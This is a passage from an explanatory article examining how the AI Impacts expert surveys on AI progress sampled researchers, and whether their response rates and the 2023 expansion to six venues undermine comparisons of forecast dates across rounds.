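# Who counts as an AI expert in the AI Impacts surveys, and whether their forecasts can be compared across rounds

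## How the surveys chose whom to ask, round by round

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of artificial intelligence researchers. AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, runs it with academic partners. Its co-founder Katja Grace led the 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 rounds. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do particular tasks and jobs, when they will be able to do all of them, and how good or bad the consequences might be. The best-known result, from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, is a forecast of a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047.

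For ESPAI, AI Impacts counts as an expert anyone who published at one of a few named venues in the year before the survey. It needed its own definition because AI researchers have no official register like the ones medical boards keep of doctors. The rule is narrow, but outsiders can check it. It covered two venues in 2016 and 2022, and six in 2023, so the 2047 forecast came from a wider group of venues than the previous round's 2060 forecast. The 2047 forecast usually reaches the public as the view of the whole profession. VentureBeat ran it under a headline about a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years, and TIME's *Katja Grace* says the survey gives "some sense of how AI researchers are thinking about the future".

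### Papers as a mark of expertise

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws the people it invites. Even if everyone on the list answers, the results represent only the people on it.

The core of ESPAI's sampling frame is researchers who published at two annual conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS in 2016) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals, and these two put submissions through peer review. A recent paper at either is therefore decent evidence that its authors do machine learning research at a level their peers respect. It is no evidence that they can forecast, and not much evidence that they know the parts of AI outside machine learning. A doctoral student with one co-authored paper counts as much as the head of the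 laboratory. The median respondent in 2016 was six years into their career.

Grace defends the rule in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, describing the alternatives as "less transparent judgments of expertise or organic spread". The organizers could pick people they regard as experts, which would build their own opinions into the sample, or let a link circulate, which would favor people who care enough to pass it on. With a list of venues, anyone who doubts the sample can rebuild the list of names from the published proceedings, which seems a real advantage. The drawback is that the rule is crude, because who counts as an expert depends entirely on the choice of venues.

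### The question behind the headline date

ESPAI has two descriptions of the point at which machines overtake people. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. Respondents who get the HLMI question also assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Those who get the FAOL question first give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated.

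In every round, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was more than sixty years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent. The headline date of 2047 is for HLMI.

AI Impacts also asks for dates in two ways, and assigns each respondent to one of them at random. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent gives the number of years until the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, the respondent gives the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure is 40 years because of a typing error in 2016, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) acknowledges. The organizers kept the error so that later rounds would match. Both framings ask about the same belief, but the fixed-years framing consistently produces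 later dates.

Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs toward certainty. Call the curve of respondent *i* F*ᵢ*(*t*), the chance that person gives to the event happening within *t* years. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of all *n* curves:

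F(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The headline year is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may not be a year that any respondent had in mind. Suppose half the sample were nearly sure of HLMI by 2035 and the other half were nearly sure it would come after 2100. The average would stay near 50% for 65 years, and a few extra people in either group could move the headline year by decades. Real answers are spread more smoothly, but the headline year can still move either because people changed their minds or because the mix of people changed, so it matters how each survey recruited its respondents.

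To keep the survey short, the organizers send most questions to a random subset of respondents, so not everybody answers the headline question, either. The 2047 date comes from 1,714 usable answers out of the 2,778 people who took part, and the FAOL date from 774. In 2022 the numbers were 461 and 202. Because the subsets are random, this makes the results less precise but does not bias them.

### Three rounds of invitations

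For the 2016 round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, set out to survey everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. They emailed 1,634 authors, offered a financial reward, and collected 352 responses between 3 May and 28 June 2016. A demographic comparison in the same paper gives 406 respondents, and the main text does not explain the difference. The invitation left out the survey's content and goals so that it would not especially attract people with strong views on the subject.

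The 2022 round kept the two conferences, now with papers from 2021. Another research team wanted to survey the same people at about the same time. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organizers randomly assigned half of the authors to each survey. They then looked for email addresses in the papers, other public data and the records of earlier surveys, contacted approximately 4,271 people, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, between 12 June and 3 August. A random half is a smaller sample of the same population, so the split should have made the forecast noisier without making it earlier or later.

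In 2022, AI Impacts also wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a related 2019 survey, and gave them the questions they had received before, so that it could compare each person's answers over time. Changes in the sampling frame don't affect this comparison, but it covers only people who are willing to answer twice.

The 2023 round was much larger. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, started from about 21,800 names on 2022 papers at six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They put the addresses in random order and used two groups of 1,003 as a pilot, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers offered the reward to everybody, including the unpaid group. The main invitations went out on 15 October and the survey closed on 24 October.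 Of the addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 that worked. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, and another 492 opened the survey but answered nothing.

| Round | Year of papers | Venues | Share of authors invited | People contacted | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 | NIPS, ICML | all | 1,634 | 352 |
| 2022 | 2021 | NeurIPS, ICML | random half | about 4,271 | 738 |
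| 2023 | 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | all | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 |

Roughly 21%, 17% and 15% of the people contacted answered (the last figure counts only working addresses), but these percentages leave out a good deal about who answered.

The table also shows that the 2016 and 2022 surveys both selected NeurIPS and ICML authors, but from a much larger group in 2022. Half of the 2021 authors came to about 4,271 reachable people, so the full list would have held around 8,500, some five times the number contacted in 2016. Differences in how well the organizers found addresses may explain part of the increase, but most of it must be growth in the two conferences. Many people in the larger group cannot have been publishing there in 2015.

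### What changed in 2023

Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts added four venues and went back to inviting all authors instead of a random half. These changes have different effects, though popular accounts tend to describe both as the survey getting bigger. Inviting all authors gives a steadier average because it samples more of the same kind of people. The added venues bring in people whom the old rule excluded, and if they think differently, the average can move even though nobody has changed their mind.

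Each change made the round much larger. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 had a 2022 paper at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 did not. If authors from all the venues were about equally likely to open it, roughly 11,600 of the 20,066 addresses belonged to NeurIPS or ICML authors. That would be about 2.7 times the 2022 mailing, without counting anyone who qualified only through an added venue. By this rough estimate, the added venues supplied a bit over 40% of the invitations.

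AI Impacts widened the frame partly because of a limitation that Grace and colleagues acknowledged in the first round. They wrote that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning and not artificial intelligence as a whole, and proposed that future surveys also cover computer science, robotics and the cognitive sciences. They did not think the gap had distorted their main result, since a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh had put a similar question to a broad range of AI and robotics experts and found median dates within eight years of theirs. By 2023, Grace and colleagues could point to two gains from a longer list, a much larger sample and "a wider range of AI specialties". Grace adds in the FAQ that, with more people in the pool, a smaller fraction of them would have seen an earlier round and known what to expect.

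The four added venues widen the frame in different ways. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is the most similar to the original two conferences and adds researchers of much the same kind. Grace describes all three as "widely regarded as the top-tier machine learning conferences". The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) add most of the new breadth because they accept work on a wider range of AI topics. Grace notes that they are "often considered 'tier 1.5' venues". The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) is the only journal on the list, and Grace describes it as the top journal in machine learning.

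The 2023 paper describes all six venues as top-tier, which does not quite fit this ranking. Whether AAAI and IJCAI deserve the label is a matter of taste. To reach AI researchers outside mainstream machine learning, AI Impacts had to include conferences that many machine learning researchers rate a little lower. Of the people who opened the survey, 529 had published at both an original and an added venue.

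### People outside every frame

Even the six-venue list leaves out a good part of what most people would call AI research. Researchers who publish only at conferences on language, computer vision or robotics are not invited. Grace and colleagues cite a separate 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences, whose organizers put their target population at 6,323 people, more than AI Impacts contacted that year. Some of those people also publish at NeurIPS or ICML and are on both lists. The 2016 team hoped a later survey would reach cognitive scientists and roboticists, but they are still mostly missing.

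The sampling frame includes company staff only if they publish. In 2016, 21% of respondents worked in industry and 82% in academia (some did both). The rule excludes engineers who train large models but are never named as authors on a paper, and it would exclude a whole team whose employer had stopped publishing its methods.

The one-year publication window also excluded senior researchers with no paper at the qualifying venues that year, and newcomers whose first paper appeared in 2023 were too late for the 2023 round. The organizers had working addresses for 18,459 of the 21,800 people who met the definition, so they could deliver invitations to about 85% of them.

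### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, and on 31 October Grace was still describing the 2024 results as "coming soon". They have since come out as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 people who answered in 2023. Grace puts the number invited in 2024 at "tens of thousands", which is not obviously fewer than in 2023 and would mean that a clearly smaller share answered.

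AI Impacts describes the 2024 respondents as researchers who had published at "top AI venues". These were probably the same six venues as in 2023. Grace listed the biggest differences between the rounds in the FAQ after the 2024 survey was complete, and the only change of venues she included was the move from two to six in 2023. This is an inference, not taken from a published list of venues. If it is right, 2023 and 2024 are the first two rounds to share the wider set of venues, and added venues cannot explain a change in the forecast between them.

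## Do the people who answered represent the people who were asked?

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not answer any questions. The 2,778 who did are a large enough sample if their views are much like those of the people who didn't. Otherwise the survey suffers from non-response bias, and inviting more people would make the results more precise without correcting the bias. ESPAI's critics argue that people who think advanced AI is close or dangerous have more reason to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about it than people who find the subject silly.

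### Researchers who declined

Two researchers explain in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (January 2024) why they did not take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume HLMI will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't generally answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspects that this leaves a sample of people who get less email and people "keen to have their voices heard", many of them junior.

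Dietterich's refusal is a bigger concern for the forecast than Mitchell's. Dietterich declined because of an opinion about the subject, and if enough people did the same, the sample has too few skeptics. Mitchell declined mostly because of a full inbox, which distorts the forecast only if busy people expect something different from everyone else.

Some people may also decline because of who runs the survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, who ran their own survey from University College London, object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that AI Impacts has "a focus on existential risk". According to Scientific American, some of AI Impacts' money has come from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. A researcher who dislikes the movement could delete the invitation after recognizing the names on it.

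The 2022 round had already caused a similar dispute. AI Impacts reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Public figures repeated this as a fact about half of all AI researchers, although the researchers who didn't respond may have held different views. Sundin called the claim untrue in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check of it.

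Grace summarized the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, a user called lilly, who has also run surveys, argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Lilly pointed out that leading medical journals require a minimum response rate for surveys, above 60% at *JAMA* and above 65% at the *BMJ*.

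Journals might want such a rule because a low response rate leaves the views of most people contacted unknown. Suppose half of the respondents hold some view. If 70% of the people contacted answered, between 35% and 65% of everyone contacted must hold it, whatever the other 30% think. If 15% answered, the share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The extremes are implausible, but the response rate alone can't rule them out, so trusting ESPAI requires other evidence about the people who didn't answer.

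### How to count a response

The response rates for the three rounds were 21%, 17% and 15%, but the last two include everyone who answered at least one question. Grace and colleagues report that 536 of the 738 respondents finished the survey in 2022 (73%), and 2,650 of the 2,778 did in 2023 (95%). If only finished surveys are counted, participation rose from 12.5% of the people contacted in 2022 to 14.4% in 2023.

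The response rates also depend on who is counted. The 2023 rate is 13.8% if dead addresses are included. AI Impacts does not make clear whether the 4,271 people it contacted in 2022 include dead addresses. Using the 406 respondents in the demographic comparison would make the 2016 rate 25%. A large majority did not respond under any of these counts, but a difference of two points between rounds is too small to mean much.

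People who dropped out of the 2022 survey partway through can bias its results, just as people who never started can. They probably had little effect on the forecast dates. Of the 738 respondents, 711 answered at least one question about timing, so most of those who left did so later. Questions near the end of the survey are more vulnerable to bias from drop-outs.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton to show that a 15% response rate is normal. The analysis, written as guidance for industry, found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys. Rates fell as mailing lists grew, and Hamilton's figures suggest something like 10% for a list of more than 20,000 people. Lilly replied that 26% is a lot higher than 15%, and that few of the other surveys can have paid respondents as well as ESPAI did. Hamilton's figures are also twenty years older than the survey. They show only that ESPAI's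 response rate was about what could be expected, which doesn't rule out bias.

A closer comparison is the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, whose results first appeared in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). They emailed 99,516 authors of AI-related preprints in the summer of 2024, sent two reminders and paid nothing. AI Impacts gives their response rate as 4%, next to 15% for ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%. The 7.6% is the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the 4% is the 4,260 whose answers went into the analysis. Neither was calculated in the same way as ESPAI's 15%, but the two surveys can be compared stage by stage:

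| Survey | Opened or started | Answered something | Finished | Analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | – | 21.5% | – | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | – | 17.3% | 12.5% | – |
| ESPAI 2023 | 17.7% | 15.0% | 14.4% | – |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 7.6% | – | 5.3% | 4.3% |

On both measures the two surveys share, ESPAI's 2023 response rate was more than twice that of O'Donovan and colleagues. Some of that gap may come from stale addresses, since O'Donovan and colleagues used papers going back to 2020 and counted everyone on their mailing list. They also compare their response rate with the 8% that Bao and colleagues got in a survey of AI scientists, and they accept that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to answer. Their survey can't show whether ESPAI's respondents are unusual, because it didn't ask respondents to forecast dates. Only about 3% of their respondents named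 existential risk as their greatest worry, but someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

### Attempts to reach the uninterested

The organizers' main defense is that most people did not know what the questions would be, so they could not have decided whether to answer based on their opinions about HLMI. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it gave some clues, since it included some of the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds, which had by then attracted a good deal of press.

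Grace has some evidence that the names made little difference to the response rate. In 2022 she varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation. These included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI, and one version had none. She writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that each combination of logos got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders, and that the differences between affiliations looked like noise. She was trying to get more responses and changed other things at the same time, so she doesn't present this as a careful experiment.

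Payment is supposed to attract people who have no interest in the subject, and $50 is generous for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes. Grace and colleagues give no figures for the pilot test of the payment, so the size of the payment's effect is unclear. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to lilly on the forum, argued that if people answer for the money, their views have less influence on whether they respond. He added that payment probably also skews the sample toward academics and junior staff, to whom $50 means more.

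The organizers also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Reminders seem to help a great deal, since the response rate in 2022 rose from 8% or 9% to about 17% after several of them. People who answer only after the fourth email probably resemble those who never answer more than first-day respondents do, so a difference between early and late forecasts would suggest that the respondents may not represent everyone who was asked.

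People who started the 2023 survey skipped few questions. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and even the most-skipped question got answers from 90%. This is good evidence that skeptics did not quit when they reached the questions about extinction, but it does not cover people like Dietterich, who read the questions and answered none. The 492 people who left the survey blank were about 15% of everyone who opened it. Even if all of them disagreed with a view that half the respondents held, including them would lower that view's share only from 50% to 42%. This calculation leaves out the more than 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

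Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% said "a great deal", compared with 8% in 2016. This limits how much enthusiasts could have skewed the results. Suppose half the sample expected HLMI within 20 years, including everyone who answered "a great deal". Without that group, the share would still be 46%.

However, "a great deal" is a demanding threshold. On a similar question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, this answer meant that the subject was a particular interest, and 10.3% chose it. The next option down, "a lot", meant having thought enough to have views of one's own. In total, 1,113 people, about 40% of respondents, chose one of these two options. Enthusiasts are too few to dominate the sample, but people with a moderate interest could still be heavily overrepresented.

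Grace has a better answer for the extinction question. She looked only at respondents who had given AI's social impacts little or very little thought, and so had no obvious reason to seek out the survey. Their median probability of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is probably the strongest evidence in the surveyors' favor, but it concerns risk, not dates. The 2023 paper is also unclear about how opinions vary with prior thought. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. In another, the median is 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less, which is hard to reconcile with the 71%.

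### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Non-respondents' opinions are unknown, but their backgrounds can be compared with those of respondents. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and used public information to estimate their gender, region, citation count, career stage and type of employer. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

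Grace and colleagues had made a similar check in 2016, with 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents:

| 2016 round | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |

They called these differences small, but the first three rows seem to show larger ones. Women were about half as common among respondents, and respondents had around 40% fewer citations on average. Only the regional difference was small enough to plausibly be due to chance. Both rounds support Mitchell's guess that the survey attracts junior people. That doesn't show that senior authors forecast differently, and the organizers found no significant link between citations and forecast HLMI dates in either round.

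Where people studied is the one trait clearly associated with different forecast dates. In 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were also underrepresented. Of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison of HLMI forecasts, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. If such people were 84% as likely to respond as the average, they made up about 39 ÷ 0.84, or 46%, of everyone contacted. Restoring the missing 7 percentage points would make the average forecast earlier by 0.07 × 11, or about 0.8 years.

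The estimate is rough because the paper gives the 84% for "people in Asia" but the 11 years for people who studied there, and because the headline year is not a simple average of dates. But the correction is small, and it makes the forecast earlier, while most critics suspect that the forecast is already too early. The regional gap was much wider in 2016, when the aggregate forecast was 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America. But even then, raising the Asian share of respondents to match the share among everyone contacted would have moved the date by little more than a year.

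Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, wanted the organizers to weight the answers to correct for these imbalances, though he expected only small effects. He is probably right about the effects, because the organizers found that most of the traits they measured had no significant association with people's HLMI answers. For the same reason, a good match on those traits is very weak evidence that the people who answered think like the people who were asked. Two groups with identical proportions of women, professors and Asian graduates can still disagree completely about when HLMI will arrive.

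### How large the bias could be

Lilly and Christiano disagreed mainly about size, and a simple formula makes the disagreement easier to judge. Let *p* be the share of everyone invited who hold a certain view, and suppose these people are *k* times as likely to answer as the rest. Among respondents, the view will then have the share

*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

The survey provides *s*, and solving for the true share gives

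*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the median respondent given the fixed-probabilities framing in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years. So about half of those respondents gave it at least an even chance within 20 years. If people with that view were twice as likely to answer, their share of everyone asked would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 2 × 0.5), or 33%. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 22% of people with that view and 11% of the rest would have answered.

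| How many times as likely to answer (*k*) | True share if 50% of respondents hold the view | True share if 40% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 18% |

The last column is close to Christiano's example. In the comments on Grace's post, he considered the 40% or so of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the real figure would be about 20%. He thought that implausible, and said even a factor of two would surprise him, because the invitation did not mention risk and indirect influences of this kind are rarely so strong. The largest differences in response rate the organizers measured between groups were a factor of around 1.5, and he thought that was a reasonable guess for differences by opinion too. The real figure could then be 30%,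 or 50% if worried researchers were less likely to answer.

Christiano's guess seems about right, but he said he had not seen research that would help estimate the effect. His argument also depends on people not knowing what the survey was about, which becomes less true with each round that makes the news. Grace accepts in the AI Impacts FAQ that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and says a few people have written to check that their safety-minded colleagues received an invitation. She also knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve of the tens of thousands did, which is far too few to estimate anything from, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expect from this kind of research.

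If people who expect HLMI within 20 years were up to 1.5 times more or less likely to respond than everyone else, their true share would be between 40% and 60%. If they were twice as likely to respond, the true median would be perhaps 30 years rather than 20, judging by Adamczewski's figure of 50 years for the 85th percentile. This 10-year difference is nearly as large as the 13-year change in the headline forecast between 2022 and 2023. But if the bias were equally strong in both rounds, both forecasts would be too early and most of the change between them would remain, which is why Christiano thought non-response was less of a problem for comparisons over time.

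A better estimate would need answers from people who normally refuse. Lilly suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 in 2022 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. In the FAQ, Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect. If a large payment brought in many more people and their forecasts matched those of the other respondents, there would be little reason to worry that the people who answered were unrepresentative.

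## Does adding four venues distort the comparison between rounds?

Changing who gets invited can distort a comparison between rounds, unlike non-response bias, which mostly cancels out if it is equally strong in every round. The HLMI forecast fell by 13 years in the first round with the longer list of venues, after barely moving in the six years before. AI Impacts announced the new venues in the same post as a drop of "1-5 decades" in the expected time to human-level performance. Researchers may have changed their minds during the fourteen months between the rounds, which included the launch of ChatGPT, or AI Impacts may have started surveying people who already expected HLMI sooner.

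### The forecasts before and after

Grace and colleagues give these aggregate forecasts for the three rounds up to the change of venues:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Year with a 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
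| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 counts are from before data cleaning, so there were probably slightly fewer usable answers. The main text of the paper gives the 2016 FAOL date as 2136 instead of 2138, which does not affect the argument.

Only the 50% date for HLMI shows a long plateau followed by a drop. The 10% date for HLMI became four years later and then two years earlier. The 50% date for FAOL became 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, when the list of venues stayed the same, and then 48 years earlier in the next round. The first two rounds had only 97 and 202 answers, so some of that swing is probably noise, and part of the 48-year drop may be a return from an unusually late forecast in 2022. Across all three rounds, the FAOL date became 22 years earlier.

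The plateau in the HLMI date is also a little misleading, because the expected wait got shorter. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, about 37 years away in 2022, and 24 years away in 2023. AI Impacts describes the change from 2016 to 2022 as a timeline about eight years shorter. If respondents in 2022 had still answered "45 years", the date would have moved to 2067.

### Whether the drop could be luck

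Grace and colleagues tested whether the answers in 2022 and 2023 differed by more than chance would produce. They used Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme answers at both ends before comparing averages. A plain average would be useless because the analysts recorded 2023 answers of "never" as 100 million years. After trimming, the average forecast put HLMI 12.5 years closer in 2023 than in 2022 (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years) and FAOL 37.5 years closer (13.1 to 62.0). These figures count years from the date of each survey, so the predicted calendar dates moved earlier by about a year less.

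The test covered only people who got the fixed-probabilities framing, who were 875 of the roughly 1,700 HLMI respondents in 2023 and presumably about half of the 461 in 2022. There is no similar test for the fixed-years half, but the drop very likely happened there too. That half's 2023 forecast was 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both halves combined in 2022, even though the fixed-years framing normally produces later dates.

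Grace and colleagues don't mention restricting the test to the original venues, so its 2023 sample probably includes authors from all six. In that case, the result makes chance in sampling a poor explanation for the drop, but it can't distinguish a change in researchers' views from a change in who was surveyed. Running the same test on only NeurIPS and ICML authors would come much closer to separating the two.

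### Comparing authors at the old and new venues

AI Impacts could check for distortion directly in the 2023 data, because it knew where each person had published. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that "where we checked", authors from the original venues had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The journal version of October 2025 drops that qualification and adds a table of differences.

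Of those who opened the survey, 58% had a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, and the other 42% qualified only through an added venue. The 58% includes people who had also published at an added venue, because they would have qualified under the 2022 rule.

The table covers 38 milestones: HLMI, FAOL, four occupations and the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds. The 50% dates differ by 0.25 years for HLMI and 6.3 years for FAOL. The other differences are under 0.6 years, except for outperforming professional testers on all Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years). Of the 38 differences, 22 are positive and 16 are negative. The split would be more lopsided if authors at the added venues were generally more bullish about AI.

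This is reassuring, but the check is incompletely reported. Grace and colleagues give no margins of error. They also don't say which group they subtracted from which, so the minus sign in front of the 6.3 could mean that original-venue authors expect FAOL either earlier or later than the comparison group. The comparison group is unclear too, because the discussion section compares original-venue authors with the full sample, while the appendix describes a comparison between the two original venues and the four new ones.

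The two groups also agree more closely than expected. Each task got only about 250 answers, which would leave perhaps 145 people in one group and 105 in the other. On winning the Putnam mathematics competition, the difference by venue is 0.05 years, even though the confidence interval for the change between 2022 and 2023 is nearly 16 years wide. Two separate groups of that size would usually differ by more than this on many of the tasks by chance. The small differences are a bit less surprising if Grace and colleagues compared original-venue authors with everyone, because the two samples would then share more than half their members.

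### How far the new venues could have moved the forecast

Even with these holes, the check puts a rough limit on the distortion. The aggregate forecast is an average of individual curves, so the curve for everyone in 2023 is a weighted average of the curves for the two groups:

F_all(*t*) = 0.58 × F_original(*t*) + 0.42 × F_rest(*t*)

If the two groups' curves are close together, about the same weights apply to the years in which they reach 50%, so adding the new venues moves the headline year by roughly 0.42 times the gap between those years.

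If 0.25 and 6.3 years are the gaps between original-venue authors and the rest, adding the new venues moved the HLMI date by about 0.1 years and the FAOL date by about 2.6 years. If they are instead the gaps between original-venue authors and all respondents, the shifts are the full 0.25 and 6.3 years.

Adding the venues could explain the whole 13-year drop in the HLMI date only if the two groups differed by about 31 years (13 ÷ 0.42). Original-venue authors would still forecast 2060, and the rest would forecast around 2029, only six years after the survey. The approximation becomes unreliable for gaps that large, but the exact figure hardly matters because the reported gap is about one-fiftieth of that size, even on the less favorable reading.

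Yuen's test also allows a rough estimate of the missing margin of error. It compared about 230 people with 875 and had a margin of about 5 years either way. The 1,714 answers about HLMI would divide into groups of about 1,000 and 700. If these answers were as spread out as those in the test, the gap between the groups would have a margin of a little over 3 years, or about 1.4 years on the headline date. The added venues therefore probably account for no more than a year or two of the 13-year drop. The same calculation for FAOL gives a margin of about 7 years on the forecast, so the new venues could have made the 48-year drop larger or smaller by ten years or so.

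For some milestones the venues matter more than they do for HLMI. This table sets the difference by venue beside the change between rounds, with its confidence interval:

| Milestone | Difference by venue, 2023 | Years closer in 2023 than in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 0.25 | 12.5 (7.6 to 17.4) |
| FAOL | 6.3 | 37.5 (13.1 to 62.0) |
| Automating the job of AI researcher | 0.4 | 21.8 (8.6 to 35.1) |
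| Automating the job of surgeon | 0.2 | 5.9 (0.3 to 11.6) |
| Writing a bestselling novel | 0.4 | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.7) |
| Telephone banking | 1.3 | 1.2 (−0.7 to 3.1) |
| All Atari games | 4.5 | −0.4 (−2.7 to 1.8) |

For telephone banking and Atari, the difference by venue is at least as large as the change between rounds, so neither change is good evidence that researchers' views shifted. The evidence is much better for the forecast about AI researchers' own jobs, which fell by more than twenty years, because authors at the old and new venues gave almost identical forecasts.

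### Growth at the original venues

The venue check only compares people who answered in 2023, so it can't show whether NeurIPS and ICML authors that year resembled those in earlier rounds. Both conferences were growing fast. The number of authors with findable email addresses rose from 1,634 for 2015 to 2,652 for 2018, then to roughly 8,500 for 2021 and 11,600 for 2022.

On these figures, at least a quarter of the original-venue authors in the 2023 frame were new since the 2022 round. The 2016 and 2022 rounds used the same two venues, but the populations they sampled had rather few people in common, so that comparison isn't clean either.

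Adding venues distorts the comparison only if the new respondents forecast differently. In 2023, how long respondents had spent in their field had no significant effect on their HLMI dates, which suggests that adding junior researchers would matter little, although that comparison included only 208 people. Region is more of a concern, because the share of respondents who had studied in Asia rose from 30.5% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. This increase would make the headline date about one year earlier if the regional gap in forecasts were 11 years, as in 2023, and nearly four years earlier if it were 44 years, as in 2016.

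Neither figure comes close to explaining the drop between 2022 and 2023. With an 11-year gap, even switching from a sample with no Asian graduates to one made up entirely of them would move the date by only about 11 years.

### Asking the same people again

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe a 2019 survey. They invited authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML and, as a separate sample, the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey.

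The 289 usable forecasts in the new sample gave a combined 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 data by their own method, which fits a curve to each person's forecasts and takes the median of the curves' parameters. This gave a date of 2058, which was not significantly different from 2060.

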